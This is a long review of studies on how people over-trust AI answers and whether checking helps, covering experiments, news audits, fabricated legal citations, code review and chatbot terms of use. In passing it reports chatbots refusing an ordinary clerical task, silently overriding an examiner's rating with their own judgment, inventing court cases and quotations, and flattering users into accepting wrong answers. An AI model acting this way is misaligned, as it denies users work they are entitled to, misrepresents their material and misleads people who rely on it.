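More specific information has worked better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail. In tasks from three fields, this helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues count this among the more promising results but add that the evidence is still limited.

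To write such a description, a developer has to know where the system fails, and the failures have to follow a pattern that people can recognize. Zhou and colleagues found errors scattered across easy and hard questions, so a description by difficulty would have been of little use for the models they tested. A description by type of content, such as citations or exact figures, might work better, but none of the experiments in Blanchard and colleagues' review compared types of content. The review therefore doesn't show whether people check a dosage more carefully than a holiday tip.

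### Questions that make people stop and think

Some designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, don't let users continue until they have thought about the output. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthy food, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Ghosh team that compared LoRA with full tuning, tested the idea on long outputs. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing app reviews or tidying up city council minutes. Each task came with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it.

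Before giving feedback, one group had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". If participants changed their rating of how ready the output was, the researchers took this as a sign of reconsideration. They counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a faulty output in their written feedback.

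The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, significantly lower than the "what if" group's. The effect was modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the test can't show that the question reduced overreliance more than no question would. The question did lead more people to change their ratings than in the control group, with a V of 0.12.

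A second published analysis, which allowed for each person having done five tasks, contradicts the first. In it, the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times the control group's. It also ranks all four groups in the opposite order and reverses the finding that people did worse on the tasks with errors. The second analysis may have had its outcome coded backwards, in which case the 0.45 would count in favor of the assumptions question. The abstract's claim that this question "most effectively reduced overreliance" needs a corrected analysis or a repeat of the experiment.

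Here too, participants' opinions did not match the results. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said that the "what if" question interrupted their train of thought, while others said that looking for assumptions helped them start assessing a text they had found hard to judge. The questions send people back to the plan and the task, not to an outside source, so they are better suited to finding a missing step than a false date.

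### Friendly and chatty answers

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and got a false answer, written in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

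The experiment also varied how people could check answers. Some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some had to click it to proceed, and some had none of these. Trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. Liao and Sundar measured skepticism through credibility ratings and verification through clicks.

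This is one of the clearer results in favor of checking, but part of the difference may come from who chose to press the optional button, since those people may already have been more suspicious. Those who had to press it are a better test, but the news release gives no separate figures for them. The button also led to a ready-made check, while looking up a medical claim on the open web takes longer and may turn up the same claim again.

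Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne studied warmth in more detail. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right and three wrong answers. The chatbot wrote in a neutral style for roughly half the participants. For the rest, it gave the same content but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered at the end to explore the topic further.

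The warm style raised agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers, making the odds of agreeing about twice as high (an estimate of 0.72 in log-odds). In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, the warm style raises an otherwise average participant's chance of accepting a wrong answer from about 35% to about 53%. The result is not very secure (p = 0.03), and warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people looked things up. Accuracy can stay the same while agreement rises, because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick one of the two other wrong ones.

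Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training a model to be warm made it less accurate. Here the researchers held the content constant, so the effect came from how readers responded. A warm chatbot could therefore do harm both by making more mistakes and by leading readers to accept more of them, though nobody in these experiments measured both effects together.

Not every pleasant manner has this effect. In *Polite AI Mitigates User Susceptibility to AI Hallucinations* (2025), Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed false answers with true ones. Politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things, and it is too early to conclude that a curt chatbot is safer.

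### Who checks, and what it gains them

Earlier researchers had mostly asked participants whether they used other sources. Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages people opened, using a browser extension that participants agreed to install, and put a web search button on each question page. They report that 87% of participants used at least one means of checking during the experiment, and that overreliance remained. The 87% includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. About 72% opened a page outside the chatbot.

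Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot itself. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The same attitudes helped participants with some answers and hurt them with others. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how the odds of a correct final answer changed for participants one standard deviation above average on each measure. A value of 1 means no change.

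| Participant's attitude or knowledge | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts chatbots in general | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Thinks the question is hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Feels familiar with the topic | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Knows terms such as "token" and "hallucination" | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |

Trusting the chatbot helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong, and doubting it has the opposite effect. The third row shows that people who felt familiar with a subject were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Only knowledge about chatbots helped people with wrong answers without making them significantly worse at handling right ones. It did not make people check more often, so it may have helped them judge what they found.

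Participants' accuracy depended far more on whether the chatbot was right than on anything they did. The statistical model estimates that a typical participant had about a 70% chance of choosing the correct option when the chatbot was right and about 23% when it was wrong. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%.

Visits to ordinary web pages had no measurable link with accuracy. This is weaker evidence against searching than it seems, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. For example, one question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list also ranks Venezuela ahead of Colombia. A search for the area of a lake or the date of a treaty would rarely be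 this misleading.

Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting another AI tool because people who did so were more accurate, though their follow-up analysis gives little support for this advice. People who generally used other AI tools more were more often right, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. This suggests that people who consult several tools tend to be more accurate for other reasons. Individuals did give slightly better answers when they sent the original chatbot more messages than usual. The chatbot could search the web, which may have let it correct itself.

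In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants, mostly young people from two universities, as they ranked items for survival on the moon, summarized an article and planned a trip using a language model. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's answers and checked which ones ended up in the finished work. Participants who let few errors through read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted, while those who let many through skipped that reading and copied whole sections.

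Some of them were also skeptical of the false information, but they checked it only by asking the same model a follow-up question, and then accepted it. These habits were correlated with overreliance in the logs, but changing them might not reduce it, because a person who knows little about the subject may both copy more and miss more errors.

Other experiments support checking only under certain conditions. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on false news and found that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Searching helps when it leads to better sources than the one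 that made the claim.

### When the person and the model work together

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the model would be wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues let errors occur naturally in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). They gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain it and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

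| Percentage correct | Model alone | People assisted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9 | under 34.5 |
| Appropriate care | 56.3 | under 44.2 |

The assisted participants did no better than the control group. Blanchard and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in the exchange between person and model, so the model's errors alone can't explain the gap. Overreliance can't explain the low score for conditions either, because nearly 95% of participants would have named a relevant condition if they had adopted the answers the models gave when tested alone. Either people gave the models less information than the models had in the solo test, or people failed to pick out or accept the right suggestion.

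This limits how much the usual advice to check answers can help. A person who leaves out a symptom may get an answer that is correct for the symptoms they described but not for their actual condition, and looking up that answer will confirm it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show that they do.

Experts may not know when to check an AI's answers, though their expertise should help them spot errors. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using some tasks the AI could handle and others it couldn't. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that even experts may struggle to tell where a system is likely to do badly.

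### Planted errors and watched participants

Randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral chatbot is a good way to learn whether warmth has an effect, but a poor way to learn how many errors people accept in ordinary life, because much of the setting is artificial, including the errors. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half the time. People who notice this have good reason to check everything, while users of a chatbot that is wrong once in 50 answers may stop checking. The researchers had first planned to use questions that chatbots had answered badly in an existing collection, but found that current models could answer most of them.

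The stakes are also low. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues earned an extra 10 pence for a right answer. Someone with a sick child or a court date has far more reason to check, but may also be more anxious, hurried and eager to believe a reassuring answer. An experiment with quiz questions can't show whether the stronger reason to check outweighs those pressures.

Participants know they are being watched, and the procedure itself can make them suspicious. After every question, Yazan and colleagues asked people which option the chatbot had chosen and how hard they thought the question was for it. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install a tracking extension. Those who stayed may be unusual, and the share who opened other pages is probably higher than it would be at home.

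Other instructions encouraged participants to rely on the model. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the model to finish, told them to use it, and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously. Participants who copied a paragraph unread were partly responding to these conditions. The setting resembles that of many people who work under deadlines with a tool their employer wants them to use, but it doesn't represent someone looking up a history question in their free time.

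Most of the experiments also end after one session, too soon for habits to form. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots used personal information about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot more than this personalization did. If trust changes within five days, a single hour with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show how carefully the same people would check its answers after a year.

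## Errors and checking in everyday use

Tests of public chatbots, court decisions and company logs record errors that nobody planted, whereas most experiments on reliance use planted ones. None includes a base model doing the same work, so they show how often finished products fail but not how much tuning contributes to those failures.

### Factual questions in 2026

Chatbots now answer most plain factual questions correctly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's BBC News reports over two weeks in February. The questions came from six regional services, including the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish ones. The best systems answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, even about events reported only hours earlier. Their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write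 their own answers. People seldom give a chatbot a list of options, so the lower result is closer to everyday use.

A model can't have learned the day's news in training, so these scores depend on web search as well as on the model. In *AA-Omniscience*, which tests recall, GPT-5 answered about half the questions incorrectly. The gap between the two tests doesn't measure what search adds, because the questions differ too. Search also doesn't remove all errors, since a tool can retrieve a real judgment and still misdescribe it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with document retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

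The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether chatbots give the same answer from one day to the next, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from this project. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story about the report, the charity put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. That comes to about 7,700 answers if none are missing. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation, but some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave 2025, the year of the women's team's European title, on some days and 2022 on others.

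A careful reader would have missed one of Gemini's mistakes. Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total of 14,526 up to August 1, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total included August 1, so the answer covers one day too many. To find the mistake, the reader would have had to check the official figure for January to June.

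Other answers were out of date. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on September 15, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the real problem is that chatbots sound equally confident whether their information is current or outdated.

Error rates are higher in some tests that focus on contested subjects. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Full Fact (2026) had earlier asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation, sometimes after the charity had published an article about it. These questions help find weak points, but their error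 rates don't apply to everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

It is hard to say how far error rates have fallen since InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues' 21% figure measured made-up content in answers based on a supplied text, and none of these newer tests repeats that measurement. Developers' reports don't settle the matter, because each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. The closest thing to a repeated test of everyday answers comes from the BBC and spans less than a year.

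### What the news audits counted

The BBC published its first study of chatbots' answers about the news in February 2025. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) summarizes the results. More than half of the answers had significant errors, and about a fifth introduced factual mistakes such as wrong dates, numbers or people. About one in eight of the quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or made up.

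The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC then ran a larger study, which Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes. It involved 22 public service media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The questions included why Justin Trudeau had resigned and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. As Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* explains, the testers used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers. The security association ASIS International reports these results:

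| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for poor sourcing, missing context, or opinion presented as fact, so an answer could be true and still have a significant problem. For accuracy alone, the figure is 20%. A missing or misleading source also makes an answer harder to check.

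On BBC questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. According to Gizmodo, Gemini's accuracy improved the most, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not improve. Copilot improved the most on sourcing, where Gemini made no progress.

The graders may also have affected the results. At the German broadcaster DW, 53% of the answers to its own questions had significant problems, compared with 45% overall. Harder questions or stricter journalists could explain the difference. The graders saw the answers without the chatbots' names, which prevents favoritism toward one product, but they could still have been strict with all four. Broadcasters have a stake in the results because chatbots can draw readers away from their websites.

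Neither study shows whether people would have been better informed without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes that comparison for one kind of question. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected this premise. InstructGPT, by contrast, had accepted a false premise when it gave a balanced account of why people eat socks after meditating. Across all 30 questions, the chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time.

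To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only responses that didn't challenge the false story at all. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results by this measure, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is small, since each question accounts for more than three percentage points of a chatbot's score. Still, it suggests that a chatbot's errors aren't always a reason to prefer a search engine, at least when the chatbot can search the web.

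### One task, three attempts

Most audits use each question only once, so they can't show whether a chatbot would do the same job properly another time. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had 12 chatbots perform a clerical task three times each. The chatbots received a 60-question endocrinology exam and had to list eight details about each question, such as its type, difficulty and chapter, but did not have to answer the questions. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites with free or standard accounts, in late May and early June 2026.

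An item counted as correct only if all eight details matched the answer key, and a failed run scored zero. The table shows five of the 12 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Completed runs | Items correct in completed runs | Items correct over all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | 100% | 33.3% |
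| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Three of these chatbots made no mistakes in the runs they finished but failed completely in one or two others. GLM-5.1 once refused to read the file, Kimi K2.6 once hit a tool-use limit, and Gemini twice declined with the reply that it was only a language model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single-run test would have ranked all three among the best. That is likely for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but a single run of Gemini would have had a two-in-three chance of failing.

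Three runs are also too few to establish that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot that fails in 10% of its runs has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of completing all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could therefore still fail occasionally, despite its perfect score.

A refusal wastes time, but the user can see it. GPT-5.5's problem was less obvious because it completed every run but shortened or reworded the topics that each question tested. The researchers counted the shorter wording as wrong, though some users might accept it. The most troubling result was that, for one exam question, four models replaced the examiner's rating of the required level of knowledge with their own. A user who checked only that the table was complete would have missed this change.

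### Invented cases in court filings

The first well-known court case in which such errors had consequences is *Mata v. Avianca*, where two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in June 2023, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The penalty was $5,000. The legal data company Vaquill reports that the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court.

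The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to make other lawyers more careful. Two years later, he called that expectation naive and pointed to a growing database of similar cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the database. These are its totals at three points:

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
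| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The first total comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the last from Vaquill. Between May and October, the database grew by about five decisions a day.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He leaves out decisions in which that reliance was only alleged, though he includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He finds some cases through other people's reports and invites readers to send more. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) also counts suspected cases, so the two totals measure different things.

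It is hard to tell from the total how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors go unnoticed. The 2,184 decisions would represent about 2,400 faulty filings if courts caught nine in ten, and almost 22,000 if they caught one in ten. The increase is just as hard to interpret, because more lawyers use AI and judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases.

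Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, and only 116 of the lawyers' 587 entries record a professional sanction.

The database is also a poor guide to which chatbots make the most errors. 466 of the lawyers' entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most. Between 30 and 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers, which is consistent with the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in such tools.

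Some errors are harder to catch than an invented court case. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by the company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Searching for a case by name exposes invented cases, but catching the other two kinds requires reading the judgment, so they probably go unnoticed more often and their true share may be larger.

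Invented citations have also got past people whose job includes checking them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appellate decision, quoted invented passages of a law and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The court said the draft should never have been published and called the errors clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court disagreed that they were clerical and moved the case to another judge. Charlotin's database also lists a case before Georgia's Supreme Court that involved both a prosecutor and a judge, and a Quebec arbitrator's award that a court annulled because it relied on invented authorities.

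Similar errors occur outside the courts. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would refund part of its fee for a government report on welfare penalties. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed its use of an OpenAI model only in the corrected version. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found the errors because he knew the field well enough to doubt the references. Errors in a report that no specialist reads might never be recorded.

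### Reviewing twice as much code

Surveys are better at measuring how many people use AI than how carefully they check its output. Hicks cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure doesn't measure how many of them opened the cases they cited. Even answers to a direct question about checking would depend on people's memory and candor, and a chatbot company's logs can't record whether a user then consulted a book.

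Software development leaves better evidence because the software used to review changes records each step. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year.

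| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

Output more than doubled, but He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. In their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The researchers are more certain that AI had an effect than of its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

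People were still doing about as much careful reviewing as before, but the amount of code to review had doubled, so a smaller share of pull requests got a written comment. As a rough calculation, multiplying output by that share gives about eight commented pull requests per developer each month at the start and nine at the end. The number without any human review rose from about two to 14. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and mostly handled the extra work by approving changes without comment.

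He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that were never merged into the program rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because the company had begun to let automated reviewers approve some changes.

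The stable revert rate is better evidence, but it doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a serious problem. They may fix smaller faults with another change, and some faults appear only after the study period. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The reviews that no longer happened might have caught little, or the problems they would have caught may not have surfaced yet.

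When the researchers compared the company's pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labeled requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval. Human review therefore seems to have declined because there was more to review overall, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less attention. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

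Evidence from other organizations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from another person. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Human comments per line of code also fell, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

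Review speed can also be misleading. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests written by AI agents were merged faster on average than those written by people, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. But pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments, so a quick merge isn't necessarily a careless one. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower and easier to assess.

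*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people had written with AI in the open-source projects it examined were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of these pull requests came from contributors who did not own any of the code. Projects normally examine such contributors' work more closely, but when these contributors used AI, their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

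## What users are told to check, and how checking can work

Software developers often have colleagues who review an AI's work, but most other people have to review it themselves. Chatbot companies make this a condition of use. Contracts, professional rules and the law determine who has to check what, and who is liable for missed errors.

### What the companies ask

For years, OpenAI has shown a one-line notice in ChatGPT saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are stricter and require users to evaluate all output for accuracy before they use or share it, whether or not it is important. Users also agree not to treat output as their only source of facts, and not to use output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, jobs, housing or medical care.

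Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output without independently confirming it. They also warn that an inaccurate answer may look accurate because it is so detailed. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations did make readers more confident, even when the answers were no better.

In its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, Microsoft (2025) asks users to check information before they make decisions or act. The same terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". Reddit users noticed this line first, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating, as ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes to its broader Services Agreement, in force since September 30, mentions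 a clearer scope for the Copilot section but no new advice on checking.

Google asks users of NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about documents they supply, to evaluate all output carefully before relying on it, and not to rely on it in medical or legal matters. The wording appears on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

Businesses that build products on these models take on the duty to check output and may have to pass it on to their users. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for evaluating output. Anthropic's customer terms, in a copy published by the reseller Carahsoft, also require the business to tell its users to check factual claims independently. The company that releases an open model may never deal with the people who read its output. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 warns that the model may give inaccurate answers and asks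 developers to test it for their own application before releasing anything, but those developers decide whether to warn readers.

The terms now cover actions as well as answers. Anthropic and Microsoft both hold users responsible for what the software does on their behalf. A person can check a drafted email before sending it, but if the software has already sent it, checking can only limit the damage. The advice to check actions is therefore practical only if the product asks for approval before it acts.

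Warnings inside answers have become rare, at least in medicine. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models released over several years, and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for images. General warnings have had weak effects in experiments, so the decline may matter less than it seems. But a disclaimer inside an answer reaches people when they are about to act on the answer, and few of them will have the terms of use open then.

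### Rules for organizations and professionals

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a profile of generative AI risks as voluntary guidance for organizations. The profile uses the word "confabulation" for confidently stated falsehoods, and lists overreliance among the risks of people working with AI. Its suggestions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. An organization that follows this suggestion does some of the checking that consumer terms leave to the individual.

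For American lawyers, the main guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from July 2024. It interprets the association's model rules, on which most states base their own. Lawyers must understand roughly what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They must review the analysis and citations in anything they submit to a court. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts does not have to reread them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate.

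Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

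None of this applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not cover asking a chatbot for a recipe or the date of an event. OpenAI's terms prohibit using output about a person for several kinds of decisions that the Act treats as high-risk, such as those on credit and employment.

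### Who answers for an error

The American terms leave most losses with the user. OpenAI limits its liability to what the user paid for the service in the preceding 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula but counts only the preceding six months. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone with a free account could recover at most $100 from either. Anthropic and Microsoft also ask users to cover the company's losses from claims that arise from their use of the service. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

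Consumer law changes OpenAI's liability in Europe, though users are still told to check. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the United Kingdom, contain the same duty to evaluate output. For private use, however, they omit the $100 formula, and OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that result from its own breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable. The American limits still apply to business use. A court would have to decide whether a loss from an unchecked answer was foreseeable when the company had told the user to check.

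A company that puts a chatbot on its own website is in a weaker position, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket, but another page of the website correctly stated that he could not. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

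A small-claims tribunal decided the Air Canada case, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was probably not an instruction-tuned model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Air Canada was also giving information about its own fares, whereas a general chatbot that misstates them is describing another company's policy. The decision supports holding a business to what its chatbot tells customers about the business, but it gives little help to someone who wants to recover a loss from the model's developer.

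Courts also treat invented authorities as a lawyer's failure to verify, not as an excusable tool error, according to Blanchard and colleagues. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a custody dispute in British Columbia, the court ordered a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by ChatGPT to pay costs and audit all her files. In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how an organization or professional verifies output, and that disclosing that the output may be wrong gives limited protection.

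Advertising can also create liability. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the same organization may post a disclaimer and run advertisements that encourage people to ignore it.

### Whether users should carry the cost

A good argument for asking users to check answers is that only the person who will act on an answer knows what depends on it and how accurate it has to be. A developer can't tell whether a question about a drug dose comes from a novelist or from a parent with a sick child. Lawyers, accountants and engineers already sign for work that juniors and software have helped to produce, and their clients pay them partly for that. If developers had the duty to check instead, they might make their models refuse many useful requests,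 and training a model to abstain can eliminate a large share of its correct answers.

The argument against relying on users to check output is that they are poorly placed to do it, because they often ask about subjects they don't know. Developers' reports also tend to leave out calibration figures, so users have to decide how far to trust an answer without data that the developer could collect. A developer can also fix an error once for everyone, which would save millions of users from each looking up the same fact.

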